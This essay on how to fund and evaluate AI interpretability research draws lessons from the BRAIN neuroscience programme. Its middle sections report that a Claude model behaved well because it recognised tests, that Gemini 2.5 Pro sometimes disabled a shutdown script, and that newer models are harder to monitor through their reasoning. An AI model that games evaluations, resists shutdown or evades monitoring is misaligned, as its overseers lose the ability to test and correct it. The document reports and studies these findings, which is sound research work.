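The results from 2026 are mixed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to a test on which sparse autoencoders had done badly. It measures steering, which means changing what a model writes by altering its internal activity. When they chose and labelled the features with a supervised method, the results came close to those of LoRA, a common way of retraining part of a model. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to how people had picked the features. But a supervised method needs labelled examples, and much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that researchers didn't have to know what they were looking for.

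### Tasks first or tools first

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now started from a task that matters for safety. They recommended trying the simplest methods first and designing a new tool only when those fail. This is nearly the opposite of BRAIN's plan, which was to build tools first.

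Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activity on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern linked to being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

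In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team traced this to two conflicting instructions by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its internals. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each print-out reveals little and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may fail on future models. As evidence of progress, Gao cites a simple behaviour that researchers explained in 2022 with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained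 behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though it had to train new models designed to be easier to understand.

One commenter answered that full understanding of a large AI system is unattainable because no person could hold all its detail in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. Gao concedes that the goal may be impossible but thinks the benefits of success justify the attempt.

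Anthropic has since moved some way towards Nanda's position. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had historically aimed to understand models fully. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Leading laboratories are putting more emphasis on particular questions partly because they have urgent ones to answer, so the change doesn't prove that the ambitious programme would have failed.

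### Who pays for the tools

The clearest example of public investment in shared equipment is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers study the inner workings of large models on remote computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million for it. When Northeastern University (2024) announced the grant, no such infrastructure existed. NDIF now offers free access and says that few institutions could supply the necessary computing power themselves. Cost can therefore still limit which experiments researchers can run, even if the models themselves pose no obstacle.

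In June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a university research programme on the interpretability and control of AI systems and their resistance to attacks. Projects will receive between $750,000 and $3 million, according to Griffin (2026), a guide for grant applicants.

There is much more private money, but figures for what the large laboratories spend on their interpretability teams, and totals for philanthropies, are harder to find. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that Anthropic has backed, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's interest grew after its AI caused security breaches that its staff struggled to explain. The price would have exceeded the $4.9 billion that reviewers expected NIH's whole BRAIN programme to cost, although a purchase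 price is not a research budget.

Advocates want the government to do more. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes grants, prizes and tax credits but gives no dollar amount. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment* asks Congress for $30 million a year for five years to map brains, partly in the hope of making AI safer. The MICrONS map is a reason for caution about that hope, since its supporters have yet to name an AI system that it improved.

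### State goals as questions

A funder can ask each programme to name the questions it will answer as well as the capabilities it will build. The field met BRAIN's target for faster image analysis, but the goal of explaining mental function had no test, so nobody can say how close the field came to it.

Google DeepMind's team had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An earlier progress update listed the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The autoencoders did scale, and newer designs reconstructed a model's activity more accurately. But Nanda and colleagues write that they learned little in the first six months about whether the features gave a readable account of a model. They didn't know how useful a given gain in accuracy was.

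A better target would be a question whose answer others can check. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it. The exercise was imperfect because the teams could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the challenge was just finding the right text.

The roundworm signal map is the best counter-example from neuroscience, since it came from a broad survey that didn't target any particular behaviour. AI has similar cases. In a project that Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they noticed a pattern of activity linked to the model's usual persona, which gave them something specific to test. A commenter on the pragmatic vision adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would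 change the world.

If funders require each project to address a specific question, applicants will tend to choose ones they can answer before the grant ends. A programme that takes on harder questions will also have more failures to report than one that measures progress by the number of probes it builds. Funders would be sensible to exempt part of the budget from this requirement.

### Test tools on known answers and against simple methods

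Of the five rules, this one has the strongest evidence. The microprocessor study showed that standard methods can give convincing but unhelpful answers about a system that engineers fully understand. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to expose a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders. The two comparisons with linear methods changed researchers' minds more than earlier gains in accuracy had. Such tests are also much easier in AI, because a researcher can build a network with known contents, while a neuroscientist seldom knows which neuron produced a spike.

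But applying the rule too strictly would eliminate tools that need time. Calcium indicators needed about fifteen years of development, and a funder who had insisted in 2000 that calcium imaging outperform electrodes might well have ended the work. In a milder example, Jørgensen and Hansen found that a tool that had failed a comparison did much better when people used it differently. A poor result is therefore a better reason to delay wide adoption than to stop all development.

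*The pragmatic interpretability trap* identifies a further risk. If funders judge interpretability only by whether it beats methods that don't look inside the model, work will survive because it passed that test, not because it produced understanding. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which presents a new tool, gives a reason to measure both performance and understanding. Features that reconstruct a model's activity well are not necessarily useful for changing its behaviour, so the researchers score the two separately.

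The simple methods can also become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Nanda's team solved the shutdown puzzle by reading what the model wrote. If reading a model's output stops working, tools that examine its internals will be more useful than today's comparisons suggest, but someone will need to have built them by then.

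### Fund theory in its own right

Laboratories scaled up sparse autoencoders before anyone knew whether a model contains a definite set of "true" concepts for them to find, and Smith and colleagues still don't know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the related question of whether the available data could ever single out one explanation as correct. Zhao and colleagues answered a similar question for brain recordings with their calculation about dimensionality.

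Theory is also easily underfunded when it shares a goal with data analysis. The two shared a goal in BRAIN, and the grant scheme for theory received 7% of the money for circuit research. A separate budget for theory would avoid this.

But sparse autoencoders are a counter-example, because they grew out of decades of theory about sparse coding and still gave disappointing results. The fly's compass is another, because researchers couldn't test the theory behind it until they had the right instruments. Theory seems to help most when it makes a distinctive prediction that experimenters can soon check.

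Theory costs little compared with microscopes or computing, but it is hard to judge. Marder complained of theorists who ignore biology, and a theorist of AI could likewise spend years on a simplified network that differs from real models in important ways. A funder would have to accept that many theory grants will produce nothing useful, and may not know which ones for a long time.

### Pay for upkeep and shared formats from the start

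NIH expects to spend up to ten years connecting BRAIN's separate data archives. Interpretability researchers could avoid some of this work by agreeing early on how to store and describe a model's activity.

They also need equipment that outlasts a single grant. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau asks the government for a working group on standards and sustained funding for research projects such as NDIF, which Bau directs. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models, shows the risk of short-term funding. NSF began it in January 2024 as a two-year trial and promised no support afterwards. In September 2026 the agency committed $35 million over five years, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026).

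However, AI tools can go out of date faster than an archive of brain scans. Google DeepMind released a public set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, but Smith and colleagues later concluded that those for chat models had been trained on the wrong kind of text. Soon afterwards, the team turned mainly to other work. If a funder had set up a long-term fund for these tools in 2024, it might now be paying to maintain tools that their makers no longer prioritize. Users of Neurodata Without Borders found that shared formats have limits too.

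Upkeep also takes money from new research, about $7 million a year for the national resource. Premature standards can do harm too. FAS suggests standard measures of interpretability but admits they are "potentially premature". Funders could reduce this risk by first supporting what every method needs, such as access to models and well-described data, and leaving standards for particular methods until later.

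### Fix the date and independence of the evaluation

No outside panel seems to have done the assessment of BRAIN due in 2024, and the 2019 review was not fully independent. The group that wrote it reported to an advisory committee of the NIH director, and asked the committee only to recommend that the programme consider the group's suggestions. A funder could prevent such problems by naming the date, the evaluator and the main tests before awarding any money, and by promising to publish the result.

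The record of sparse autoencoders is a good argument against relying too much on independent evaluators. Smith and colleagues published damaging results about a tool their own team had helped develop, and Kantamneni and colleagues published damaging results after hoping for favorable ones. But Smith's team at Google could move to other projects without losing its funding. An agency that needs money from Congress, or a laboratory that needs its grant renewed, has more to lose by being candid.

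Independent experts may also be scarce. Even Barez and colleagues' survey, written mostly by people at universities, has some authors from Anthropic and from Martian, a company that works on interpretability. A funder might have to pay statisticians or neuroscientists to learn enough about AI models to judge the work, which would be slow and fairly expensive.

Choosing when to evaluate a tool is also difficult. A panel that judged sparse autoencoders in early 2025 would have missed the better steering results of 2026, while one that waited until 2030 might report too late to affect any decision. It would be safer to evaluate twice, checking early on whether other researchers can use the tool and later what they have explained with it. For the later check, evaluators could alter part of a model and ask each team to predict how the model's behaviour will change.
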